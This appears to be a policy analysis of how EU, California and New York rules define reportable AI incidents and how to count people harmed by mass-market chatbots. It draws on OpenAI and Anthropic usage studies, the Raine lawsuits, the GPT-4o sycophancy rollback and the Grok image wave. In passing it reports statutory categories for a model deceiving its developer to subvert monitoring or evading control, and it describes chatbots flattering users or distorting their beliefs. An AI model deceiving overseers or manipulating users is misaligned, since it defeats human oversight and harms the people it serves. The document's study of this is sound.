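The European Commission counts life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function, and any condition that requires a hospital stay as serious harm to health. It also counts psychological illness that keeps someone from significant everyday activities. An illness that puts someone in hospital for three nights clearly qualifies. Feeling sick at home for a day probably does not, although an upset stomach could arguably count as a temporary impairment.

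The draft's only figure for the size of a harm concerns property. Damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. If an AI coding tool ran a faulty command that left a 1,000-euro laptop unusable, the damage would have to exceed only 50 euros. The Commission also lists other factors, such as permanence and the effect on people's livelihoods, and says that seriousness should generally take account of the scale and monetary value of the harm. It is unclear whether the loss of a single laptop would count as serious under all of these factors together.

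The Commission sets a much higher threshold for infringements of fundamental rights, even though that part of the definition doesn't include the word "serious". An infringement would be reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights "on a large scale", because authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action. The chatbot's disclosure of one phone number would no longer be reportable. The Commission gives examples, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, but doesn't specify a number for "large".

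An AI system leads to harm "indirectly" if other people's decisions come between the system and the harm. For example, a system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on that reading and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient suffers. The test is whether the harm would probably not have occurred without the incident. The patient with the two medicines fairly clearly meets this test, unless she had already been taking both.

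The Commission limits the reporting duty to harm from a system's intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This is a real limit for a credit-scoring tool, but it would exclude much less for a chatbot whose provider advertises it for almost everything.

The draft is less clear about whether a wrong answer is an incident at all. The Commission describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended, or as well as the provider's documentation states. A chatbot that gives wrong drug answers exactly as often as its documentation predicts might therefore not be malfunctioning. But the Commission's examples of incidents and malfunctions include simple misclassifications, which suggests that a single error can count even if the overall error rate is normal.

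### The state of the EU rules in December 2026

The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It appears not to have published a final version by December 2026.

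One reason for the lack of urgency may be that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), is an amending law that entered into force in July 2026. It moved the start of the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

Read literally, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because it was not itself postponed. But the sections that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so its reporting duty currently covers few or no systems.

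Under the Omnibus, a provider that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities. For example, a provider that sells a hiring tool based on its own model would report to the AI Office under both duties.

The Omnibus does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Of the EU's two reporting duties, only the one for these models is therefore in force, and the Act gives fewer details about it than about the other.

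### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train "frontier models". These are general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
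- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first item in the statute does not include damage to property, although some summaries of the law add it. If thieves steal a model's weights and use them to cause 20 million dollars of damage without injuring anyone, the theft is not a critical safety incident under the first item, and the damage is far too small to qualify under the second.

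The figures are in the definition of a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than 1 billion dollars in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

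- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a developer's share price does not count towards the billion-dollar threshold. The definition also excludes risks from information a model gives out if people could find it elsewhere in much the same form.

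The wrong drug answers could never meet this definition, however many people they injured. Patients receive the answers in separate conversations, so it is hard to call them a single incident. Even if a court treated them as one, giving bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct. A provider could learn that its chatbot's advice had put 5,000 people in hospital and have nothing to report under SB 53, unless someone argued that a model that gives dangerous advice is out of control.

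The definition is less clear when a disaster falls short of the figures. Suppose a model gives expert help to someone who releases a nerve agent in a railway station, killing 12 people. There may well have been a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths, and the release certainly caused harm. But because the death toll did not exceed 50, the more natural reading is that the catastrophic risk did not materialise and the developer has no duty to report, though a state official might well read it the other way.

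The first and third kinds of incident require much less harm, since any bodily injury to one person is enough. California is stricter here than the EU, where harm to health must be serious. These triggers are hard to meet because the injury must result from either a breach of the weights or a loss of control, and the statute does not define loss of control. Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm.

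California law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unlike the EU's Code, the law does not require developers to report incidents that they only suspect their models caused.

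The report can be very short. It contains the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the Office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Only these developers face a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation, for failing to report an incident.

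### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. That version used the term "safety incident" and set the main figure higher than California's, at death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least 1 billion dollars in damage. But it also covered four kinds of event that need not have harmed anyone:

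- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

Developers had to report an event of this kind if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". They had to do so within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

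The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which passed them in 2026. The amended Act closely follows California's definitions, including the term "critical safety incident" and the figure of more than 50 people. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reports, which go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

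The amendments made the reporting rules much weaker overall, although they lowered the threshold from 100 people to more than 50. Under the 2025 version, a developer whose model weights were stolen would have had three days to report the theft if it clearly increased the risk of a disaster. Under the amended Act, the developer can wait until somebody is injured, which may be long after the thieves have copied the weights. A company that has signed the EU's Code would have five days to report the same theft, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

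### Low and vague, or high and exact

The EU's triggers are low, since one hospitalization is enough, but nearly all the terms that determine whether a provider must report are open to dispute. A provider has to judge whether the harm was serious, whether its model indirectly led to it, and how likely a link must be to count as "reasonably likely", so two careful companies could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

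California and New York set a high threshold for catastrophic harm and state it in exact figures, such as more than 50 deaths. Other triggers, including "loss of control" and "materially increased" risk, are as open to interpretation as anything in the EU's rules. But an ordinary failure of a mass-market chatbot will rarely come close to any of these triggers.

| Rule | Who reports | Harm needed | Number | Do near misses count? | Deadline |
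|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Any of the four harms in Article 3(49) | None | No | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Providers that sign the Code | The same four harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | None | Only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The same four harms | None in the Act; over 5% of the purchase price for property in the draft guidance | No | 2, 10 or 15 days |
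| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or bodily injury from a weights breach or loss of control; catastrophic harm; none for deception | More than 50 people or over $1 billion, for catastrophic harm only | Only deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (replaced) | Large developers of frontier models | Critical harm, or none for four kinds of event | 100 or more people or at least $1 billion, for critical harm | Yes, with evidence of increased risk | 72 hours |
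| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | 72 hours |

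## Counting the people affected by a rare failure in a mass-market model

A count of the people affected could fill the gap between the EU's threshold of a single hospital stay and California's of more than 50 people. DORA already sets such a threshold at more than 100,000 clients or more than 10% of those using the service. These figures work badly for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because a rare failure can affect more than 100,000 people every week without coming near 10% of users. Applying either figure also requires deciding who counts as affected.

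### Four meanings of "affected"

When a bank's payment app stops, the people who depend on the app, the people who get bad service and the people who suffer for it are largely the same. With a chatbot, they are different groups of very different sizes:

- people exposed to the faulty model, meaning everyone who used it while it had the fault;
- people who received a bad output;
- people harmed, meaning users who suffered the harm in question, whatever caused it;
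- people harmed because of the model, who would have been all right without it.

Suppose the chatbot that sometimes gives wrong advice about medicines has 50 million users in a month, and 40,000 of them get a wrong answer about whether two drugs are safe together. In the earlier example, 110 users went to hospital with drug reactions that month, and 100 of them would have gone anyway. The number of people affected could be 50 million, 40,000, 110 or 10, depending on whether it includes all users, those who got a wrong answer, those who went to hospital, or only those who would not otherwise have gone. The incident exceeds both of DORA's figures if all users count as affected, but reaches neither on any of the other counts.

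The provider can use its account records to count the people exposed, but only for its own product. If five million shoppers use a pharmacy chain's assistant built on the model, the provider may see only traffic from one business customer, and a literal count of clients would be one. Bad outputs are harder to count, because the provider has to check a sample of conversations or run software over all of them. Hospitals know who had a drug reaction but seldom know what the patient read beforehand. Nobody can directly observe who was harmed because of the model, so researchers can only estimate that number by comparing groups of people.

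DORA counts clients who could not use a service or were otherwise harmed by the incident. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is the number of people harmed because of the model, which is the most relevant number but also the hardest to get.

### OpenAI's figures

The best-known figures on rare problems among chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. It doesn't give numbers of people, so those below assume 800 million weekly users, the total that OpenAI's chief executive had recently stated, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

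| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several of these signs, so the rows overlap and cannot be added to get a total. For suicide, the share of messages includes less explicit signs that the share of users leaves out.

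The 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania are more than five times DORA's fixed number of 100,000, but far below 10% of users, which would be 80 million people. In a service of this size, any problem that affects more than one user in 8,000 (0.0125%) in a week exceeds the fixed number.

Whether a provider reaches the fixed number also depends heavily on its size. A company with 140 million weekly users and the same rate of 0.07% would have 98,000 people with these signs, just under the threshold. DORA's drafters partly intended this, because 560,000 people in trouble are a bigger problem than 98,000. But a bank exceeds 100,000 clients when something has gone wrong that day, whereas a very large chatbot would exceed that number permanently, and the authority would learn little about any particular week from a report that is due every week.

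OpenAI's figure of 560,000 counts people whose messages contained possible signs of an emergency, regardless of how ChatGPT replied, so it is not a count of ChatGPT's victims. Of the four groups, the 560,000 most closely match the people harmed from any cause, though some may not have been harmed, because a possible sign is not a diagnosis. Many would presumably have been ill without ChatGPT, so even a chatbot that always replied perfectly could have more than 100,000 such users. Some may have seen a doctor because ChatGPT suggested it.

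OpenAI separately estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had led to 65% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in difficult conversations about mental health. It did not publish how common such responses were before or after the update. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated model met the standards 92% of the time and the earlier version 27%. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

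OpenAI did not say what share of the 560,000 people received a bad response each week before the update, so an outsider cannot tell whether the number affected exceeded DORA's threshold. If the share was 20%, 112,000 people were affected, which is over the threshold, and a 65% cut would bring the number down to 39,200. If the share was 10%, the number was 56,000, which was under the threshold even before the update.

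Even the definition of a bad output is partly a matter of opinion. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and how the model should and should not respond. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and those who rated responses agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI cautioned that its estimates of how many users show these signs "may change materially" as its methods and users change. It appears not to have published newer estimates by December 2026.

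### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic's main published evidence of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers more than mental illness. It examines "disempowerment", which occurs when talking to an AI assistant leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. For example, a user may come to believe in a conspiracy because the chatbot keeps confirming it, or immediately regret sending a partner a message the chatbot wrote.

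Researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also grouped and summarised similar conversations so the researchers could see patterns without reading people's chats.

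The ratings mostly measure a conversation's potential to disempower someone. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
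| Signs that a user had actually taken an action against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

Researchers who studied chatbot conversations found no actual cases of distorted value judgments, but did not conclude that there were none. A user who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A provider that counted only complaints would therefore miss many of the people affected.

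For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the researchers estimate that about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. DORA's threshold, however, is based on the number of clients affected. If the same people had such a conversation every day, 76,000 people would be affected in a week, which is below the threshold. If each person had only one a week, the total would be 532,000. The study doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because it analysed each conversation in isolation.

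The paper also warns against treating the rates as precise. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. That is close enough to show broad patterns, but a difference of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one, which matters a great deal if a rule counts only severe cases. The screening step also dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. In a separate sample of conversations rated by users, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

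### How a good classifier gives a bad count

Nobody can read all the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, so a provider has to rely on software to flag the worrying conversations. For rare problems, even very accurate software produces mostly false alarms. OpenAI makes this point in a footnote comparing its system to a medical test for a rare disease.

Three quantities determine how bad this gets. Prevalence is the share of users who really show the signs. Sensitivity is the share of those users that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of all other users that it correctly leaves alone. Imagine a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and take OpenAI's 0.07% as the true prevalence. Among 800 million users:

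- 560,000 people really show the signs, and the classifier flags 504,000 of them;
- about 799.4 million people do not, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or about 799,000.

The classifier flags about 1.3 million people, more than twice the true number of cases, and only 39% of those flagged are real cases. If nobody showed signs of psychosis or mania, it would still flag 800,000 people, eight times DORA's threshold. To keep false alarms below 100,000, its specificity would have to be above 99.9875%.

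A provider that knows its classifier's error rates can correct the count:

true prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the classifier flags 0.163% of users, and the formula recovers 0.07%. But the answer depends on the false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure. If the provider overestimates that rate by one user in 2,000, taking it to be 0.15% when it is really 0.1%, the same flags give an estimate of about 115,000 people, which is just over the threshold. If it underestimates the rate by the same amount, taking it to be 0.05%, the estimate is about one million, roughly ten times the threshold.

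Checking a random sample of the flagged cases by hand works better. If experts review 1,000 flags and find that 39% are real, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the provider knows that the classifier has found roughly half a million real cases. The provider still has to estimate how many cases the classifier missed. The experts also have to read the private messages of people who may be very ill, and they will not always agree on which cases are real.

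OpenAI did not publish the error rates behind its 0.07% figure, so it is unclear how far that figure is from the true one. Any rule that depends on such a count should require the provider to submit the error rates with it. The rule should also specify whether the threshold applies to the raw number of flags or to the corrected estimate, since the two differ by more than 700,000 people in this example.

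### The background rate

Even if the count is perfect and 560,000 users have signs of psychosis or mania, some of them would have had the same signs without chatbots. The share of people who would have these signs anyway is the background rate. Only the cases beyond that rate, called excess cases, are harms caused by the model.

A small excess is very hard to find by subtraction. If a survey put the background rate at 0.069%, the expected number of cases would be 552,000 and the excess 8,000. But if the survey could be off by 0.002 percentage points in either direction, the expected number could be off by 16,000. The chatbot might then have harmed as many as 24,000 people or prevented as many as 8,000 cases.

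ChatGPT's users are also not a random sample of the population. Sharma and colleagues found that people turn to AI assistants when they are already in crisis, so comparing users with non-users could make a chatbot look harmful when it merely attracts people who are unwell. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction if some people become too ill to use a chatbot.

Providers can get a better estimate by giving a new version of a model to randomly chosen users first. Suppose 10 million people get the new version and 10 million keep the old one. In the following week, 7,000 users of the old version show signs of psychosis or mania, and 7,400 users of the new one do. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 240, so the new version is probably responsible for most of the 400 extra cases. At the same rate, there would be 32,000 additional people affected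 a week among 800 million users.

This assumes that the provider can recognise every case. With the imperfect classifier described above, the new version would produce about 360 more flags, but false alarms would add enough noise that a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. A version that led users to talk more about their symptoms would also look worse than it was. Because the experiment only compares the two versions, it cannot detect harm that both cause equally.

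### One death and 32,000 extra cases

If the experiment did give a clear result, the provider would have good evidence that its new version harms people, but it could not identify any of them. As with the 110 hospital patients, the chance that the model caused the harm in any one case is low, here 400 in 7,400, or about 5%. That may well fall short of the Code's "reasonable likelihood".

A death is easier to link to the model, because there is a known victim, a date and often a record of the conversation. If the record contains something alarming, the provider has reason to suspect a link and may have to report the death, even if the person would have died anyway. The provider might therefore have to report a death its model did not cause, while it could leave unreported 32,000 extra cases of illness caused by the model.

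This is partly reasonable, because an authority can investigate a death, and signs of psychosis in a chat are not proof of serious harm to health. But a randomised comparison is usually better evidence of cause than one person's chat history, however shocking. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, where they applied a set of proposed reporting criteria to ten AI incidents. They found that, for a single interaction, nobody can determine whether psychological harm from a chatbot would have occurred without the AI. The criteria worked for this kind of harm only when they assessed many cases together.

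The death of Adam Raine shows that the question can be hard to answer even with a full record. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) quotes one of their lawyers as saying a jury would see that Raine "would be alive today if not for" decisions by OpenAI and its chief executive.

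OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a court filing, it argued that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

Neither of OpenAI's points settles the matter. A person can be at high risk for years and still die because of something that happened shortly before their death. A chatbot can suggest seeking help a hundred times and still do harm with other replies. The court has to decide what would have happened without the chatbot, which cannot be determined from the chat history alone.

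In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that the case be handled together with similar suits (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In October, lawyers filed four more suits, which they expected to be added to the joint proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused Raine's death.

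Courts can take years to decide whether a model caused a death, while the Code allows ten days to report one. If reporting required proof of causation, no reports would arrive in time to be useful, so a reasonable suspicion has to be enough for individual deaths.

The lawsuits also show that the number of clients affected is a poor measure of how serious a case is. The judge's order covers 12 cases. The lawyers described eight of them in their request for the order, and five of those eight concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five people are 0.005% of the number of clients in DORA's threshold.

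### Weighting cases by severity

A regulator could fix the count by giving serious harms more weight. For example, it could assign one point to a day's illness, 100 to a hospital stay and 10,000 to a death, and require a report at 10,000 points. One death would be enough, as would 100 hospital stays or 10,000 people ill for a day. Gomez and colleagues favour a broadly similar approach. They considered making the number of people affected a separate criterion, but rejected this and treated it as one factor in an incident's severity.

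A weighted count would also solve a problem with a five-level severity scale that treated level 4 as severe. With figures applied to each level, neither psychological harm from chatbots nor the sexualised fake images that users made with Grok reached level 4 in any one category of harm. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine these ratings, as a weighted count could by adding points.

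The objection is that somebody has to choose the points. Suppose a model makes 9,000 people ill for a day and puts nine in hospital. That comes to 9,900 points, so the provider does not have to report the incident. If the regulator had given a hospital stay 250 points instead of 100, the total would be 11,250 and the provider would have to report it. No measurement can show which number is right. It is harder still to decide how many points to assign when someone's classmates have passed around a fake nude picture of them. Points also magnify errors, since one death wrongly attributed to the model would count as much as 10,000 real stomach upsets.

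With a separate threshold for each level of severity, a regulator would not have to add deaths and minor illnesses into one total. One suspected death could be enough to require a report, while minor illnesses would require one only in large numbers. The regulator would still have to choose the number for each level.

### A lower number for children and vulnerable people

The same reply can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Gomez and colleagues propose that harm should count as more severe when it affects vulnerable people, for example when a chatbot reinforces delusions in somebody who already has psychosis. Developers already try to predict users' ages and detect signs of mental illness, but do not use the results to judge how serious an incident is. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix note that the states' complaints emphasise risks to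 children and the company's assurances to parents.

The simplest version of this idea is a lower threshold, such as 1,000 children instead of 100,000 people. But if 40 million of a chatbot's 800 million users were children, 1,000 of them would be only 0.0025%. A very large provider would exceed the lower threshold even more easily than the general one, again every week. For psychosis and suicide, nearly everyone counted is already vulnerable, so the lower threshold would replace the higher one.

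It makes more sense to raise the severity assigned to an individual case. A regulator might treat a harm that is moderate for an adult as serious for a child, and require a report on that basis without needing to count children.

Either version requires the provider to know who is vulnerable. If software that predicts age mistook 1% of the 760 million adults for children, it would add 7.6 million adults to the 40 million children. Better predictions need more personal data, but according to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse OpenAI both of failing to check properly whether users are children and of collecting children's data without proper consent. A provider could also avoid the stricter rule by not trying to find out who is vulnerable, unless the law required it to. This is much less of a problem for a single reported case, because the family or a doctor can usually tell the provider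 how old the person was.

### Rates for each kind of harm

The remaining option is to replace the number of people with a rate for each category of harm, such as 700 users per million with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Rates let a regulator compare small and large providers, and separate categories prevent a common, mild problem from obscuring a rare, serious one.

Providers' figures are comparable only if the providers define each category the same way, and at present they do not. Gomez and colleagues point out that OpenAI's category for signs of mental illness overlaps with Anthropic's category for disempowerment but is not the same, so nobody can compare or combine the two. The units differ too, since OpenAI counted users in a week and Anthropic counted conversations. Such categories are easy to get wrong. Gomez and colleagues themselves describe OpenAI's 0.07% as covering suicidal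 thoughts as well as psychosis and mania, although OpenAI gave a separate and higher figure for suicide.

A rare failure can also affect many people. At a rate of one case per 100,000 users, 8,000 of a model's 800 million users would be affected. If the harm is a hospital stay, a regulator would surely want to know.

A rate can fall without anyone being safer. Suppose a chatbot has one million users, of whom 700 show signs of psychosis, and then gains another million who only use it to write code and show no such signs. The rate drops from 0.07% to 0.035%, but 700 people are still affected. This effect could be large in practice. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, software development made up about 40% of conversations, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

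A regulator could deal with this by requiring a separate rate for each subject, such as the rate among people who ask about their health. The provider would then have to sort its conversations by subject, and would have some freedom in how to define the subjects. Even a well-defined rate needs a baseline, because 700 users per million may be alarming if the figure was 400 last month but unremarkable if it has been 700 all year.

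## Duration, repetition and harms with no clear start or end

Any threshold that relies on a baseline must account for time. DORA does this for each incident separately, with limits of 24 hours for duration and two hours for downtime. This approach works for some AI model failures.

### Failures with dates

The duration of an outage is easy to measure. If a chatbot stops responding to all users at 14:00 and is back at 14:45, the provider's logs show both times to the second, and nobody disputes what "working" means.

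DORA would not apply because the provider is not a financial firm, but the EU has similar rules for digital services under NIS2, its general cybersecurity directive. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) covers a list of services that includes cloud services, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks, but not chatbots or AI models.

A provider might still count as a cloud company. Springlex's *Article 7 Significant incidents with regard to cloud computing service providers* (2024) reproduces a definition of a cloud service as one that allows "broad remote access to a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". A model that other companies pay to use by the request fits this definition fairly well. A consumer chatbot may fit too, since the directive's recitals treat software delivered over the internet as a form of cloud computing.

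A cloud company must report when its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, so a 45-minute outage would be reportable. It must also report when access is limited for over an hour for more than 5% of its EU users or more than one million of them, whichever is fewer. But these thresholds cover only events that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. If a chatbot stayed online but gave dangerous answers for hours, the incident would probably not qualify.

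A faulty update can also have a clear start and end. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people. OpenAI later wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

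The incident lasted between two and five days, depending on which of these moments count as its start and end. Either figure is well above DORA's 24-hour threshold, so the choice would not affect whether the incident met it. There was no downtime, because ChatGPT never stopped working.

This incident had an end because OpenAI could go back to an earlier version. That version's responses were presumably a little flattering too, but returning to it restored the previous level of service, as a bank does after an outage.

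Even where duration is easy to measure, it is a poor guide to how much harm a fault did. A fault that spoils one conversation in 1,000 would spoil 600 if it went unnoticed for 60 days in a specialist tool with 10,000 conversations a day. In a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the same fault would spoil about 17,000 even if engineers fixed it after four hours. A reporting threshold of 24 hours would cover only the first case. Duration is more useful for accountability, because it shows how long the provider took to notice a problem and fix it.

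When nobody noticed a fault begin, the provider can run a detector over stored conversations and look for the week when the fault became common. This works only if the provider still has the conversations and the fault began with some change. The wrong answers about medicines in the earlier example did not begin with a change. The chatbot has given them since its first day, so they have exceeded the 24-hour limit since the second day.

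### When many small harms are one incident

Most chatbot failures happen within single conversations, and each may be too small to report. Sidhu and colleagues' list of open problems includes whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many. Existing rules treat such repeats in four different ways.

| Rule | Which events can be grouped | Effect of grouping |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Incidents with the same apparent root cause, at least two within six months | Small incidents become reportable if together they meet the ordinary test for a major incident |
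| NIS2 rules for digital services | The same | Small incidents become reportable only if together they meet the test for financial loss |
| EU Code of Practice | Similar serious incidents that occur before the report on the first one is due | The company may cover them in the reports on the first |
| California, SB 53 | None: the deaths, injuries or damage in a catastrophic risk must arise from a "single incident" | None |

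Under Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024), repeated incidents count together only if they meet a financial criterion. Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive* gives this as an actual or possible direct loss to the company of more than 500,000 euros or 5% of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower. Two 20-minute outages therefore have their costs added together but do not count as one 40-minute outage.

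The Code's permission to group incidents reduces paperwork, but every incident in the group must already be serious on its own, so a thousand harms that each fall slightly below the threshold still don't have to be reported. Of the four rules, only DORA's could require a company to report minor harms of any kind once there are enough of them. Gomez and colleagues consider the lack of such a rule in AI law one of the main reasons harms go undetected, and their main example is Grok.

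### The images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, people began replying to other users' photos to ask Grok to undress the person in them, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

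Gomez and colleagues report about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but they wrongly describe this as the volume "at peak" and wrongly credit the figure to AI Forensics, a European research group. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, calculated it as an average over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, according to a Bloomberg story in The Star, *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). AI Forensics made no hourly count. For the group's report on the affair, *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images from the week up to 1 January and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

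Two other estimates cover the whole wave. The hourly averages here come from dividing each total by the hours in its period.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 160,000 | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of women, a conservative estimate | 1.8 million | 8,300 |
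| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Just over 3 million | 11,400 |

Both averages for the whole wave are higher than Oh's figure of 6,700 an hour, so that figure was almost certainly not the peak. Oh may have seen only part of what Grok posted, or measured on a quieter day.

The figures for children differ more. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, about 0.5%, and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Bouchaud found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing among 20,000, or 0.15%, but studied a different week and used a different method. Even a threshold of 1,000 images would have given the same result with any of these counts.

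The start and end of the incident are harder to identify. The number of images jumped on 31 December, when more people learned what the model would do. Nobody has reported that the model itself changed that day. On 8 January X limited the feature to paying users, and in the following week it announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people in bikinis. By 13 and 14 January the share of images on X with people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), but Grok's own app and website still produced more explicit pictures than X ever had. Depending on what counts as the end, the incident lasted nine days or two weeks, or was still going on when AI Forensics last checked.

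Public archives also disagree on the number of incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1329* covers the whole wave, but its editors opened a separate entry, *Incident 1385*, for pictures of a woman who had just been killed in Minneapolis, and noted that it was part of the first. The OECD's automated monitor created at least three entries within a week, including *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026).

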